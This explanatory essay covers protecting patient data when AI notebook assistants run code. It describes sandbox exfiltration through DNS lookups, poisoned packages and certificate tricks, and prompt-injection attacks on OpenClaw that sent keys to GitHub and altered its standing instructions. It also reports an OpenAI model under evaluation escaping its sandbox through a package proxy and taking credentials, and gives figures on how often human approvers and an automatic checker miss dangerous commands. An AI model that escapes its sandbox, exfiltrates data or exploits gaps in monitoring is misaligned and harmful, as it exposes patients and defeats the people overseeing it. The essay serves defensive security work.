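A program can send data out of a sandbox through a DNS lookup, the request that finds the address for a website name. The lookup travels from one name server to another until it reaches the server responsible for that name, and anyone who registers a name can run that server. The program can put a piece of stolen data in the name it looks up, and the reply can contain an instruction. Blocking ordinary connections doesn't stop this because the program never connects to a website.

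The security company BeyondTrust (2026) demonstrated the whole attack, starting with instructions in a CSV file. When an assistant read the file, it generated code that opened a two-way channel through name lookups. BeyondTrust then used the interpreter's own permissions to read invented customer records, keys and revenue figures from cloud storage and send them out. AWS's starter software made this worse because its default permissions let the interpreter read all of the customer's stored files and secrets.

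Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately reported the same weakness. It attributed the weakness to the sandbox's need to reach Amazon's storage service, S3, which programs find by name. Unit 42 warns that customers often give an interpreter broad permissions because they trust the word "sandbox". Those permissions can increase the damage when the isolation fails.

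AWS took more than seven months to close the route. BeyondTrust reported it on 1 September 2025. AWS released a fix on 1 November but withdrew it, and in December decided to change its documentation instead and recommended a different network mode to customers who needed complete isolation. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS blocked the attack on 15 April. According to The Hacker News (2026), the issue had a severity score of 7.5 but no CVE number.

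BeyondTrust praised AWS for using a microVM, and its isolation remained intact throughout. AWS said its services were "operating as expected", since S3 needed name lookups. That may explain the design, but a customer who had read "no external access" had no reason to expect any lookups.

### Package servers

Researchers often need a library that the sandbox doesn't include. Many organisations handle this with a package proxy, a server that fetches packages from public sites so that the sandbox never contacts those sites directly. The proxy has an internet connection, and like any software it can have flaws.

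An OpenAI model under internal evaluation escaped its sandbox through such a proxy, according to InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026). The model exploited the proxy, which was on the sandbox's allowlist, to reach the open internet. It then entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained datasets and cloud credentials. GitLab, which analysed the escape, reports that the model found two previously unknown flaws in the proxy.

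No outsider had planted instructions for the model, so removing untrusted content would not have helped. The operators had deliberately approved the internet connection, whereas in the Claude security exercises someone had left one open by mistake. GitLab concludes that a sandboxed program can potentially reach whatever is reachable from any approved server it can take over. A safer package server would hold copies of approved packages and have no internet connection of its own.

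### Why an allowlist can't judge purpose

An allowlist that includes GitHub lets an assistant download a statistics library, but it may also let a hostile program upload the patient table to a stranger's GitHub project, because both connections go to the same destination. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* explains that a list of approved sites controls which connections are allowed, but not whether the data sent over them has anything to do with the user's request.

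In *Thinking Outside The Box*, Pearl (2026) demonstrated the problem for Lasso, a company that sells AI security products. Pearl targeted NemoClaw, NVIDIA's system for running the personal AI agent OpenClaw inside the OpenShell sandbox. OpenShell's rules are stricter than a plain allowlist because they specify which programs may contact each site.

In one test, a user asked the agent, OpenClaw, to build a project from a malicious GitHub repository. Installing the project ran a script that published the agent's settings file, including its keys, to the attacker's project on GitHub. The default rules allowed both the program and GitHub. OpenClaw had refused to run an earlier version of the script, which contained a visible login token, but it flagged the disguised version only after the script had published the keys.

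In the other test, a hostile package checked which routes were open and then sent recent commands to a Discord chat server every few minutes. It also changed the file that holds the agent's standing instructions, so later sessions would start with the attacker's text. OpenClaw didn't raise an alarm. Closing the Discord route would have stopped those messages but left the altered instructions in place.

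NVIDIA replied that the attacks were outside the scope of its vulnerability programme and that NemoClaw uses OpenShell to limit their impact. Pearl disagrees, but acknowledges that no rule had been broken and that the sandbox "behaved exactly as configured". NVIDIA has a point that this is not an ordinary software flaw, but that does little to help a user whose keys are on GitHub. Pearl tested an early version and had to make four changes by hand, including one to get Discord working. Most of these only enabled functions that later versions support without changes, so they don't weaken the result much.

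More precise firewall rules can help. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, explains that Vercel's firewall can approve a single storage folder instead of a whole storage service, or allow only one kind of request to a site. A rule that allowed downloads from GitHub but not uploads would probably have stopped Pearl's first attack. It would also prevent an assistant from publishing code there, but a readmission study doesn't need to do that.

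### An approved server that passes data on

A flaw in Vercel's sandbox showed in October 2026 that even a site that accepts no uploads can play a part in a data leak. Vercel's firewall runs outside the microVM, so code running inside can't alter it. When a program opens an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the site's name and checks it against the allowlist. If the site is approved, the firewall normally lets the rest of the connection through without decrypting it.

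The security startup AIR found a way to get data past a sandbox's firewall with certificates, the digital documents that computers use to prove their identity. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that a specially made certificate could cause an approved server to contact an attacker's server and pass information to it. The firewall did not block this because the sandbox itself communicated only with the approved server.

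AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but couldn't rule it out. Vercel told AIR it needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the problem. The company had taken network leaks seriously, announcing a $1 million hacking challenge in August that covered its network controls as well as the microVM. Until a fix exists, the safest setting for private data is to deny every connection, since that leaves no approved server to exploit.

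### The connection to the model provider

Even when the code's network access is blocked, whatever it prints still goes to the model, as the first five patients' records did. If the hospital can't allow that, it has to run the model on its own machines or give the assistant only data the hospital is free to share.

Li and colleagues are concerned with data theft through this connection on the large shared computers that universities use for research. An attacker who controls an assistant there can often open files from all of a researcher's projects. The assistant's requests to the model are encrypted and go to an approved address, so network monitors can't easily tell stolen data from normal work.

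The data would go to the provider, however, and Li and colleagues assume the attacker can't read the encrypted traffic or break into the provider. The attacker would need another way to collect the data. One possibility is an account with the same provider, if code in the sandbox can use the connection directly.

AEGIS, a proposed defence, records which files an agent opens, which addresses it contacts and how much data it sends. Every second, it compares this record with a list of what the task allows. AEGIS detected all four test attacks in all three trials. The median amount of data that had left before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes. It raised no false alarms in a small sample of 42 legitimate actions.

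Those byte counts don't establish that AEGIS cut a large transfer short. The same attacks sent 50 to 521 bytes in a separate set of simulated tests, so they were probably small to begin with. Two of the four also broke rules about network addresses, which an ordinary allowlist might have caught. The tests therefore provide only limited evidence about theft through an approved connection to a model. Volume limits did matter, since AEGIS missed one of the four simulated attacks without them.

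### Keys leak faster than tables

A volume limit caps how much data can leave in a given time. It protects large secrets better than small ones, because the time a leak takes is the number of bits divided by the rate. If a limit holds a leak to 100 bits an hour, a 200-byte patient record would take 16 hours to leak, and a 10 MB table of 50,000 such records would take about 91 years.

| What leaves | Size in bits | Time at 100 bits an hour |
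|---|---|---|
| Whether one particular patient returned to hospital | 1 | 36 seconds |
| A 50-byte database key | 400 | 4 hours |
| One patient's full record | 1,600 | 16 hours |
| A yes-or-no answer for every patient | 50,000 | About 3 weeks |
| The whole table | 80,000,000 | About 91 years |

The limit protects the table very well but hardly protects the key. Keeping a 50-byte key from leaving within 90 days would require a limit of about one bit every five hours, which is too slow for any useful connection. If the hospital's database accepts connections from outside, an attacker with the key can copy the records directly from it, and the 91 years would then be irrelevant.

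The table also shows that an attacker doesn't need a whole dataset. Someone who already has the list of patients in the right order could learn in about three weeks which of them returned to hospital.

Even an awkward route can be fast if no limit is enforced. BeyondTrust's method carried about 45 bytes in each name lookup, so a 50-byte key would need two lookups. A 10 MB table would need about 220,000, or roughly six hours at ten lookups a second. Monitoring could easily detect the table transfer but would probably miss the key.

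Keys therefore need a different defence, such as keeping them out of the sandbox altogether. With Vercel's firewall, a program sends its request without a key, and the firewall adds the key after the request has left the microVM. Cloudflare (2026), another cloud company, describes a similar system in which the sandbox never receives the key. A hostile program can still misuse the connection while it runs, for instance by reading more of the database than the study needs, but it can't steal the key for later use.

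Short-lived keys also help. At 100 bits an hour, only a quarter of a 50-byte key could leave before it expired after an hour.

### The price of a total block

Tuttle argues that cutting a sandbox off completely makes many tasks impractical, because an assistant may need to install a package, query a database or upload its results. That is true of much software development but less so of a readmission study, which needs one table, one codebook and a short list of packages.

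The researcher can install the packages before the patient data arrives. Vercel lets customers change the network rules while a sandbox is running, so she could start with access to a package site, then close every connection before loading the table. A malicious package that runs while the network is open would then find no patient data to steal. But the package would still be in the sandbox after the data is loaded, and could alter the results or wait to send the data out when the network reopens. She should therefore collect the results through the provider's own file download and delete the sandbox without reconnecting it.

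A block also has to cover name lookups. Vercel's strictest setting does, but AWS's sandbox mode did not until April 2026.

An assistant can use regularly updated data without a live connection to the source. A separate program, which no model controls, could place a fresh extract from a hospital's database in the sandbox each morning. The figures would be up to a day old, which is fine for a study of past admissions but not for a ward that needs to know which beds are free now.

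Web search is harder to reconcile with a block on network access. An assistant that can read the patient table can put patient details in a search query or in the address of a page it opens. The researcher could do her background reading in a separate session that has never held patient data, then copy her notes into the closed sandbox herself. The notes may contain planted instructions, but an assistant that followed them there would have no direct way to send the table out.

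For records that identify patients, blocking all network connections seems the right starting point. If the study later needs a connection, the hospital can open that one route, knowing what data could leave through it. Starting with open access and closing routes as researchers discover them would have left AgentCore's name lookups open for months.

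## Deciding what the code may read, write and call

Even a flawless sandbox can contain a key to a hospital's whole patient database. Suppose the researcher's code can contact only that database. A hijacked program couldn't escape to the host or send records to an outside website, but it could read all the patient records, and change them if the key allows it. The database would accept each request because the key is valid.

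Isolation is separate from permission scope, which is the data a piece of code is authorised to use and the actions it is authorised to take. Under the principle of least privilege, an administrator grants each person or program only what its task needs. To compare two readmission rates, for example, the assistant needs to read a few columns of data on fifty thousand patients. It doesn't need their names, the records of other departments, or the ability to change anything.

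### Whose authority the code uses

Most notebook assistants act as the user, so their code can open whatever the user's account can open. Some products also offer assistants with their own permissions. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* describes both arrangements in Notion, a workspace for documents and databases. Notion AI acts as the person using it and sees only what that person can see. A Custom Agent's permissions cover the pages and databases that someone has granted it.

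An assistant that runs with the researcher's own permissions needs no extra setup, and it can't show her anything she couldn't have opened herself. But her permissions cover her whole job, which may include three other studies and the ward's staff rota. Anyone whose text the assistant obeys can also use those permissions. For example, a collaborator who edits the codebook but has no access to the hospital's database could plant an instruction to query it. If the assistant follows the instruction, the query runs under the researcher's name. Security engineers call a program tricked into misusing its authority a confused deputy.

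The hospital could instead give the assistant its own account, limited to the study's table. The database's log would then separate the assistant's queries from the researcher's, and the hospital could disable the account without locking her out. A planted instruction could still lead the assistant to misuse the account, but the account would have much narrower permissions than the researcher's.

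Shared accounts can also expose restricted data. Google Cloud's *Manage access to an instance's JupyterLab interface* describes hosted notebooks that run under a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. An administrator lets each user of the notebook act as that account. If the account can read a table that a user may not open, the user can still read it through the notebook.

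The rules for agents' accounts are unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible project for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They want access systems to distinguish agents from people and to link each agent to the person it acts for, so that someone remains accountable. Much of the technology already exists, such as OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without sharing a password. The paper is a draft, and they ask the public how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf.

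### Ways to narrow the scope

The simplest choice is between selected files and a whole drive. Colab's request to connect a user's Google Drive covers everything in it, as the exercise in MITRE's catalogue showed. In Gemini Notebook, the user picks sources one at a time and needs at least "view" access to add a Drive file. The researcher can then give the assistant the patient table and the codebook without sharing the rest of the folder.

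Permission to read should be separate from permission to write. The hospital can create a database account that reads records but can't change them, just as the researcher can make her original table read-only. The database or file system has to enforce the restriction, because a tool labelled "read-only" can still delete records if its credential allows deletion. An MCP server can label its own tools "read-only" or "destructive", and Notion's *Security best practices for Agent connections* warns that Notion hasn't verified those labels for custom servers.

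A database can also limit which rows and columns an account can read. The hospital's data manager can create a view, a saved query that behaves like a table, and let the study's account read the view but not the tables behind it. The view could contain each patient's study number, sex, ten-year age band, month of admission and treatment, and whether the patient returned within 30 days.

Removing names is not enough to protect patients. Suppose the table gave each patient's sex, age in years and exact date of admission within one year. With two sexes, 80 ages and 365 dates, there would be 58,400 combinations for 50,000 patients. If the patients were spread evenly, about 42% of them would be alone in their combination, and a neighbour who remembered when someone went into hospital could find that person's row. If the table instead gave eight age bands and the month of admission, there would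 be only 192 combinations, with an average of about 260 patients in each. Real patients are not spread evenly, so the data manager would still have to look for small groups, such as men over 90 admitted in a quiet month.

Credentials need their own limits. Short-lived keys are less useful to a thief, but a short lifetime doesn't restrict what a hijacked program does with a key before it expires. Keys can also leak without an attacker. If a program fails to connect to the database, the assistant may print the connection settings to find the fault, and the output, including the key, goes to the model's provider. The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance on coding assistants warns about such leaks, giving the example of an assistant that regularly sends a live service's secrets to its provider. It recommends keeping those secrets strictly separate and auditing access to them.

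An intermediary that keeps the key outside the sandbox, as Vercel's firewall does, could also check each request. In the hospital, it might accept queries on the study's view and reject everything else. In its response to NIST's draft, Project Navi proposed such a design for software development, with three containers: an untrusted one for the agent, a hardened broker, and a privileged one that runs approved actions. The broker then becomes the main target, like the package proxy through which an OpenAI model escaped, so it should be small and do very little.

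Finally, one session's data should not be available to the next. Starting a new conversation often clears only the model's input. In Hex, a commercial notebook for teams, a new thread clears the chat, but the user can still point the assistant to any table in the project's memory. The older patient table with names could stay in memory through several new conversations, until someone restarts the kernel. Sharing a notebook can also expose data, because the file usually includes saved output. A colleague who is allowed to read the researcher's code but not her data will see the five patients' records that the assistant printed under the first cell.

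### Colab, Colab Enterprise and Hex

In ordinary Colab, Google Drive's sharing settings determine who can open a notebook. Colab Enterprise uses Google Cloud's permission system, which lets an administrator grant access to a single notebook. Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM* explains that such a grant covers only actions on the notebook itself, such as editing its code. The data the code can reach depends on how the code runs, and by default it runs with the user's own access to Google Cloud.

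The separation protects data from people who merely open the notebook, but not from a colleague who can edit it. Even if he has no access to the patient database, he can add a cell that queries it. The query fails if he runs it but succeeds if the researcher does. If she asks the assistant to rerun the whole notebook, she may never look at the new cell.

A hospital can close most of this gap by turning off personal credentials. Colab Enterprise starts its machines from a specification called a runtime template. According to Google Cloud, an administrator can turn off personal credentials only when creating the template, because the setting can't be changed later. Google Cloud's *Manage access to a runtime template* shows how to grant particular people or groups access to a template, so the hospital could give the study's team a template with personal credentials turned off.

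Even then, a user can log in from inside the notebook with a Google Cloud command. This saves two tokens in a file on the machine: an access token, which expires, and a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens. Anyone who can read the machine's files can use both, and a hijacked program running there could read them too. The login gives access to Google Drive only if the user requests it. Another command revokes the login, and the user should run it as soon as she has finished.

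Google Cloud also instructs users to ask for the Colab Enterprise Admin role if they lack the necessary permissions, but notes that other roles may be enough. A hospital that follows the principle of least privilege would try the other roles first.

Hex connects to a data warehouse, a central database that combines records from many of an organisation's systems. Hex's *Notebook agent* explains that the agent searches all the data connections available to the user, except those excluded from AI use, without waiting for her to choose one. It may query several in one conversation. It can also search the web and open code and results in other projects that she mentions, if she has access to them.

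This is convenient for a researcher who doesn't know where the return dates are, but it may give the agent more information than any single table would. A readmissions table without names and an ambulance log with pick-up times and addresses might together identify patients. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user is authorised to see the result. Permissions on each table aren't enough to decide this, because the researcher may be entitled to open both tables separately.

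In Hex, an administrator can mark a table as excluded from AI, which keeps it out of the agent's usual searches. Hex's *Setup your workspace for AI agents* calls this "not a hard block", because the agent may still use the table if someone points to it. A planted sentence that names the table might have the same effect. A filter that hides parts of the warehouse is not a security feature either, since users with permission can still query the hidden tables. Hex advises customers to rely on the warehouse's own roles for access control.

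Those roles work best when each person connects with their own login. *Hex Notebook Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security company Adversa AI, reports that Hex connections can use either shared or individual credentials. With shared credentials, the warehouse applies the same limits to everyone, so any differences in access between users have to be set in Hex. Adversa AI also found that the agent cannot write to databases by default, but that Python code can read the secrets stored in a project.

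Hex has a firmer limit for requests from outside its own app, such as those from a coding agent connected through MCP. Hex's *Sensitive data connections for external integrations* explains that an administrator can mark a connection as sensitive. By default, outside programs then can't query it or read results from projects that use it. Slack, the chat service, has a separate setting, so a hospital that wants to keep patient data out of Slack as well has to check both settings.

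| | Colab | Colab Enterprise | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open the notebook | People with access to the file in Google Drive | People and groups that an administrator has approved | Members with access to the project |
| What the code can reach | Files on its machine, and the user's whole Drive if she connects it | By default, everything in Google Cloud that the user can reach | The user's data connections and the project's stored secrets |
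| What limits the data | Uploading one file instead of connecting the Drive | Narrower permissions for the user, or a machine without personal credentials | Roles in the warehouse |
| What doesn't limit it | Keeping the notebook private | Restricting who can open the notebook | Excluding a table from AI, or filtering it from view |

### The patient data under three setups

Suppose the same planted sentence takes over the assistant's code in three setups. In the first, the kernel runs on the researcher's laptop without a sandbox. In the second, she has uploaded the patient table and the codebook to a hosted sandbox with no network connection. In the third, the hospital runs both the kernel and the model in a managed environment, where the study's account can read only the view with age bands and months.

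| Hijacked code could | Laptop kernel | Hosted sandbox with uploaded files | Managed environment with de-identified columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The patient table, the older table with names, her other projects, her saved logins and, with the database key, every patient's record | The patient table and the codebook | The codebook and the study's columns, without names, exact ages or exact dates |
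| Alter | All her files, and the hospital's records if the key permits changes | The uploaded copies and the results | Working copies and the results |
| Contact | Any website and the hospital's internal servers | No address directly, but its output goes to the model's provider and to her screen | The database view and the hospital's own model; staff check results before they leave |

Moving off the laptop brings the largest improvement, because the database key and the researcher's other projects stay on the laptop. The move takes only a few minutes, but it gives the provider a detailed record of every patient in the study. The managed environment avoids giving the provider those records and leaves much less for a hijacked program to steal. It also takes the most work, because someone has to build the view, run a model and check the results.

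A hospital without such an environment could get part of the benefit by exporting the de-identified columns to a file for the researcher to upload to the hosted sandbox. That may still break the rules that came with the data.

None of the three setups would stop the false note about patients over 80, because a program can drop an age band as easily as exact ages.

### Secure environments for health and official data

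Health and statistics bodies were restricting researchers' access in similar ways long before AI assistants existed. In a secure research environment, often called a trusted research environment, approved researchers log in to a system that holds the data and analyse it there. To take a table or chart away, they submit it for an output check. A reviewer might reject a table showing that one patient in a small town had a rare disease, even though it contains no names.

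In April 2026, UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers, learned that people in China had offered its participants' data for sale online. UK Biobank (2026) describes three listings and believes that nobody bought anything from them. In two cases, a person who was not registered on the research project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases the people involved altered the data and then exported it. Its rules forbade this, and it had some technical controls to prevent it, but researchers could download their own results from its secure platform without anyone checking what they contained.

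Code that an AI assistant runs as the user could exploit the same weaknesses, although no assistant was involved in this case. Anyone with a valid login could use the platform, and a download labelled as results could contain records. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee expects output checks to make a repeat impossible, which seems optimistic because the data had been altered before export and a reviewer would have to recognise it. The committee also found little hard evidence about how easily someone could identify people in data without names, and recommended new research that takes future AI models into account.

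UK Biobank closed the platform. Collins (2026) announced in *UKB-RAP* that it would reopen in phases from September. At first, researchers would be unable to download any results. Manual checks with limited capacity would start later in the year, and automated checks by early 2027. The reopening was still in progress in December, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026). An assistant that produces forty charts in an afternoon would put a heavy load on manual checks, so researchers may have to choose a few results to submit.

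The new controls also apply to uploads. In *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, UK Biobank promises to block those from untrusted sources. This could keep out hostile software and some planted instructions, although a codebook containing such instructions would presumably get through if it came from a trusted collaborator.

Current guidance covers AI models as research tools more than it covers assistants that write code. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* forbids researchers from putting participants' records into publicly available generative AI. An ordinary notebook assistant could break this rule in its first step by printing five rows to learn the column names. The policy refers to data being "incorporated" into a model, so a provider that doesn't train on customer data might argue that the rule doesn't apply. Researchers would be unwise to rely on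 that argument, because the policy legally obliges them to comply.

The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), which links long-running population studies to official records, is stricter. Under its May 2026 policy, researchers may not bring pre-trained models into its environment or take any model out. Adding AI to an approved project requires ethical approval and, eventually, a new application. The policy doesn't mention coding assistants, but a researcher couldn't install one that came with its own model.

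The ban on taking models out is sound because a model trained on patients' records may reproduce some of them. UK Biobank treats sharing a model that can do this as equivalent to sharing the data. Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues argue in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* that traditional output checks are inadequate for such risks, and they assign specific duties to researchers and output checkers at each stage of a project. If a notebook assistant trains a model to predict readmissions and saves it as a file, a reviewer can't tell by reading the file whether it contains patients' records.

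Environments could instead provide a model themselves. Secure environments are cut off from the internet, so researchers often can't use cloud assistants there. In an article for DARE UK, researchers at University College London and the University of Bristol report a test of models that run on local computers. The models had to prepare data from a study that has followed people from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers had written thousands of lines of code to do the same job, which involved creating 102 variables. The best models succeeded up to 87.9% of the time.

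That is good enough to save a lot of work, but about one task in eight failed. Smaller models were much more likely to make silent errors. Tasks with many variables or complicated descriptions failed more often, so well-organised codebooks would help. One of the article's contributors works at UK LLC, whose policy would stop researchers from bringing in such a model. The article calls for the organisations that run secure environments to supply the models, which would avoid that problem if they agreed.

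### Whether narrow scopes make exploration impractical

Researchers often don't know at the start which data they will need, and an assistant can be useful because it looks where they hadn't thought to. Access rules designed for one question may exclude the data needed for the next. Booth and colleagues treat setting least privilege as an open problem when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need to take. UK Biobank's committee accepts that restricting access reduces both the risk and the usefulness of the data.

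A narrow scope can even cause a wrong answer. In the earlier example of patients who died at home, the researcher needs to know about the deaths to compare the treatments fairly. A cautious data manager might leave out dates of death because they can identify people. The assistant would then report that the deadlier treatment had slightly fewer readmissions, and nothing in the view would reveal the mistake. A column recording only whether each patient died within 30 days would fix this with much less risk to privacy.

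Exploration usually requires more columns but not more identifying detail. The researcher can look for patterns across treatments, wards, diagnoses and test results without seeing names or being able to change records. Each added column makes some patients easier to single out, so the data manager has to check for small groups again. But a view with forty coarse columns still allows plenty of exploration, and it is far safer than access to the whole database.

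How quickly the scope can grow matters most. If the assistant reports that the table has no dates for patients who returned to a different hospital, the researcher can ask for a column that records such returns. If a data manager can add it the same day, the researcher loses an afternoon. If the request takes three months, she has good reason to look for a way around the limits, as researchers in San Diego did when secure notebooks took too much effort. UK LLC's requirement for a new application may be justified for a new kind of research, but it would be a heavy burden for help with ordinary code.

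The objection is strongest for work that links many sources in unplanned ways, where even a fast approval process will discourage some useful searches. Protecting patient records seems to justify that loss. There is little reason to restrict the assistant's read access to public data, such as published weather records, provided the environment contains no private files or keys.

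## Human approval and automatic checks during a run

Suppose a hospital gives the assistant an account that can read only one study's table. The assistant could still write a program that drops patients over 80 or prints records nobody needs, because its permissions allow both. A person or a piece of software has to decide whether that program should run.

### What one approval covers

A notebook assistant can ask for approval for each cell, for each type of action, or once for a whole session. When Databricks, which sells data analysis software, launched its notebook agent, users could allow a single execution, everything in the current conversation, or everything until further notice. Databricks says the current version, Genie Code, lets users approve each action or turn on auto-approval.

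| Approval covers | What the user decides | What can run later without a question |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | Whether this code should run | Nothing |
| One type of action | Whether the assistant may, for example, edit files | Every later action of that type |
| One session | Whether to trust the assistant for this conversation | Every later program, including any written after the assistant reads a hostile codebook |

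Approval by type depends on how the software defines a type. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex prompted the user to approve replacing one word in one file, with an option to stop further prompts for that editing command. The same command can also edit other files. In a notebook, "run Python" is a single type that covers almost everything the assistant does.

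Other products request approval only when code needs something outside its sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this design in Codex. It also describes tools that let the user edit an action before approving it. With such a tool, a researcher could change an output file's name so that a cleaned patient table doesn't overwrite the original.

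### What a reviewer can tell from Python

A reviewer can see the file names, web addresses and deletion commands written in a cell, but what the cell does usually depends on code outside it. For example, `table.to_csv(path)` saves a table, but earlier cells determine which table and where. If those cells ran out of order, a reviewer who reads the whole notebook from top to bottom may still misidentify the table or its destination. A cell that imports a helper file also runs the code in that file, none of which appears in the approval request.

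Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or could have. In 31 of them, one cause was an approval request that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

Errors in the analysis are even harder to see. A line that removes patients over 80 is ordinary Python, and those patients may be wrongly labeled as duplicates in the comment above it. A reviewer would have to know that they are not duplicates to object.

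### How often people say yes

Most evidence about approval comes from coding agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, users approve 97% of requests to perform an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The high approval rate for actions doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless.

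Anthropic tested whether people stop harmful requests by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replacing one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the automatic check it was comparing with the testers, and the testers had no files of their own to lose. Researchers guarding real patient data might refuse dangerous commands more often, but they would have to do so far more often for approval to work as a safeguard.

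People seem to judge requests better when the consequences are described in plain words. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but "read recent bank transactions" is much easier to judge than a shell command.

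Yan also tested rules that people set in advance for four kinds of action, such as deleting something or spending money. People who set these rules blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it proposed. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them. Whether some of these actions were excessive is debatable, since nearly everyone in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

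Surveys suggest that developers who review code carefully are no more careful than others when approving an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't, so warnings alone seem unlikely to help. However, developers who inspected a diff, a line-by-line display of changes, looked more closely at four types of action, including access to personal data.

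*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller survey in which 47.7% of practitioners said they read approval requests carefully, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approvals defeat the purpose of a fast assistant, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### Ten harmful requests

Suppose a reviewer catches each harmful request with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance of catching all of ten harmful requests is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. To bring that below 5%, the reviewer would have to catch about 99.5% of harmful requests. Anthropic's testers caught 17% early in a session, and at that rate the chance of catching both of two harmful requests would be about 3%.

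The ten requests in this calculation are all harmful, and that many may arrive over months of ordinary work or in one afternoon from a persistent attacker. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, but real ones tend to cluster. A reviewer who doesn't know that importing a file runs it may miss every harmful request that relies on an import. In the extreme case, where she either catches all ten or misses all ten, the chance that any get through falls to 10%, but a failure lets all ten through. Fatigue raises the chance that something gets through, because her catch rate drops as requests mount up.

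A second check helps less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest, because both checks tend to miss the same commands. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%, and missed 116. If the testers' misses had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught 6. Adding human review to the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

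### Asking less often

A sandbox can eliminate many approval requests, because code that can't reach anything outside the sandbox doesn't need approval for each step. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut these requests by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. The remaining requests concern access beyond the sandbox and deserve more attention.

People may not pay attention to approval requests. Three of the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues paid less attention to them when the agent worked in a controlled environment. That is sensible if everything valuable is outside that environment, but the patient table is inside it. Sandboxes also add requests of their own. When a command fails in a sandbox, several coding agents offer to rerun it without one, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.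 A hospital should choose a product that lets an administrator remove the option to rerun commands outside the sandbox.

Another way to ask users for approval less often is to review what a program did instead of predicting what it will do. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts or discards them. The agent can see the effects of each command and undo them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but there were fewer interruptions with it.

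This method suits the patient table well. A researcher can judge "This run replaced your table, which now has 12,000 fewer rows" much more easily than a page of Python. YoloFS reports which files changed, so the notebook would have to add the row count. The method works only for changes that software can undo. Nobody can take back a secret that a program has read and sent, so YoloFS still asks before a program opens sensitive files.

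### A second model that judges commands

The automatic check that outperformed the testers is a second language model, which allows or blocks each risky action in Claude Code's "auto mode". Anthropic made auto mode the default on its personal and team plans in August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four dangers that the check should stop: an agent that does more than the user wanted, an honest mistake, a prompt injection, and a model with goals of its own. Anthropic tuned the check mainly for the first two. The check uses a second model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain hostile text. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons about the actions it has flagged. A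 separate filter scans incoming material and warns the agent about suspected injections.

In the hospital, such a check would probably stop a program that sends the patient table to an unknown address, because the researcher never asked for that. But it can't reliably judge a line that removes patients over 80, because the codebook might give a legitimate reason for the exclusion and the checker doesn't have access to it.

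According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the permission checker in Codex also reads shortened output from earlier commands and can run read-only queries. This gives it more evidence about where an instruction came from, but can also expose it to hostile text.

In Anthropic's first tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The check might similarly misinterpret a researcher's request to "clean the table" as permission to overwrite the only copy.

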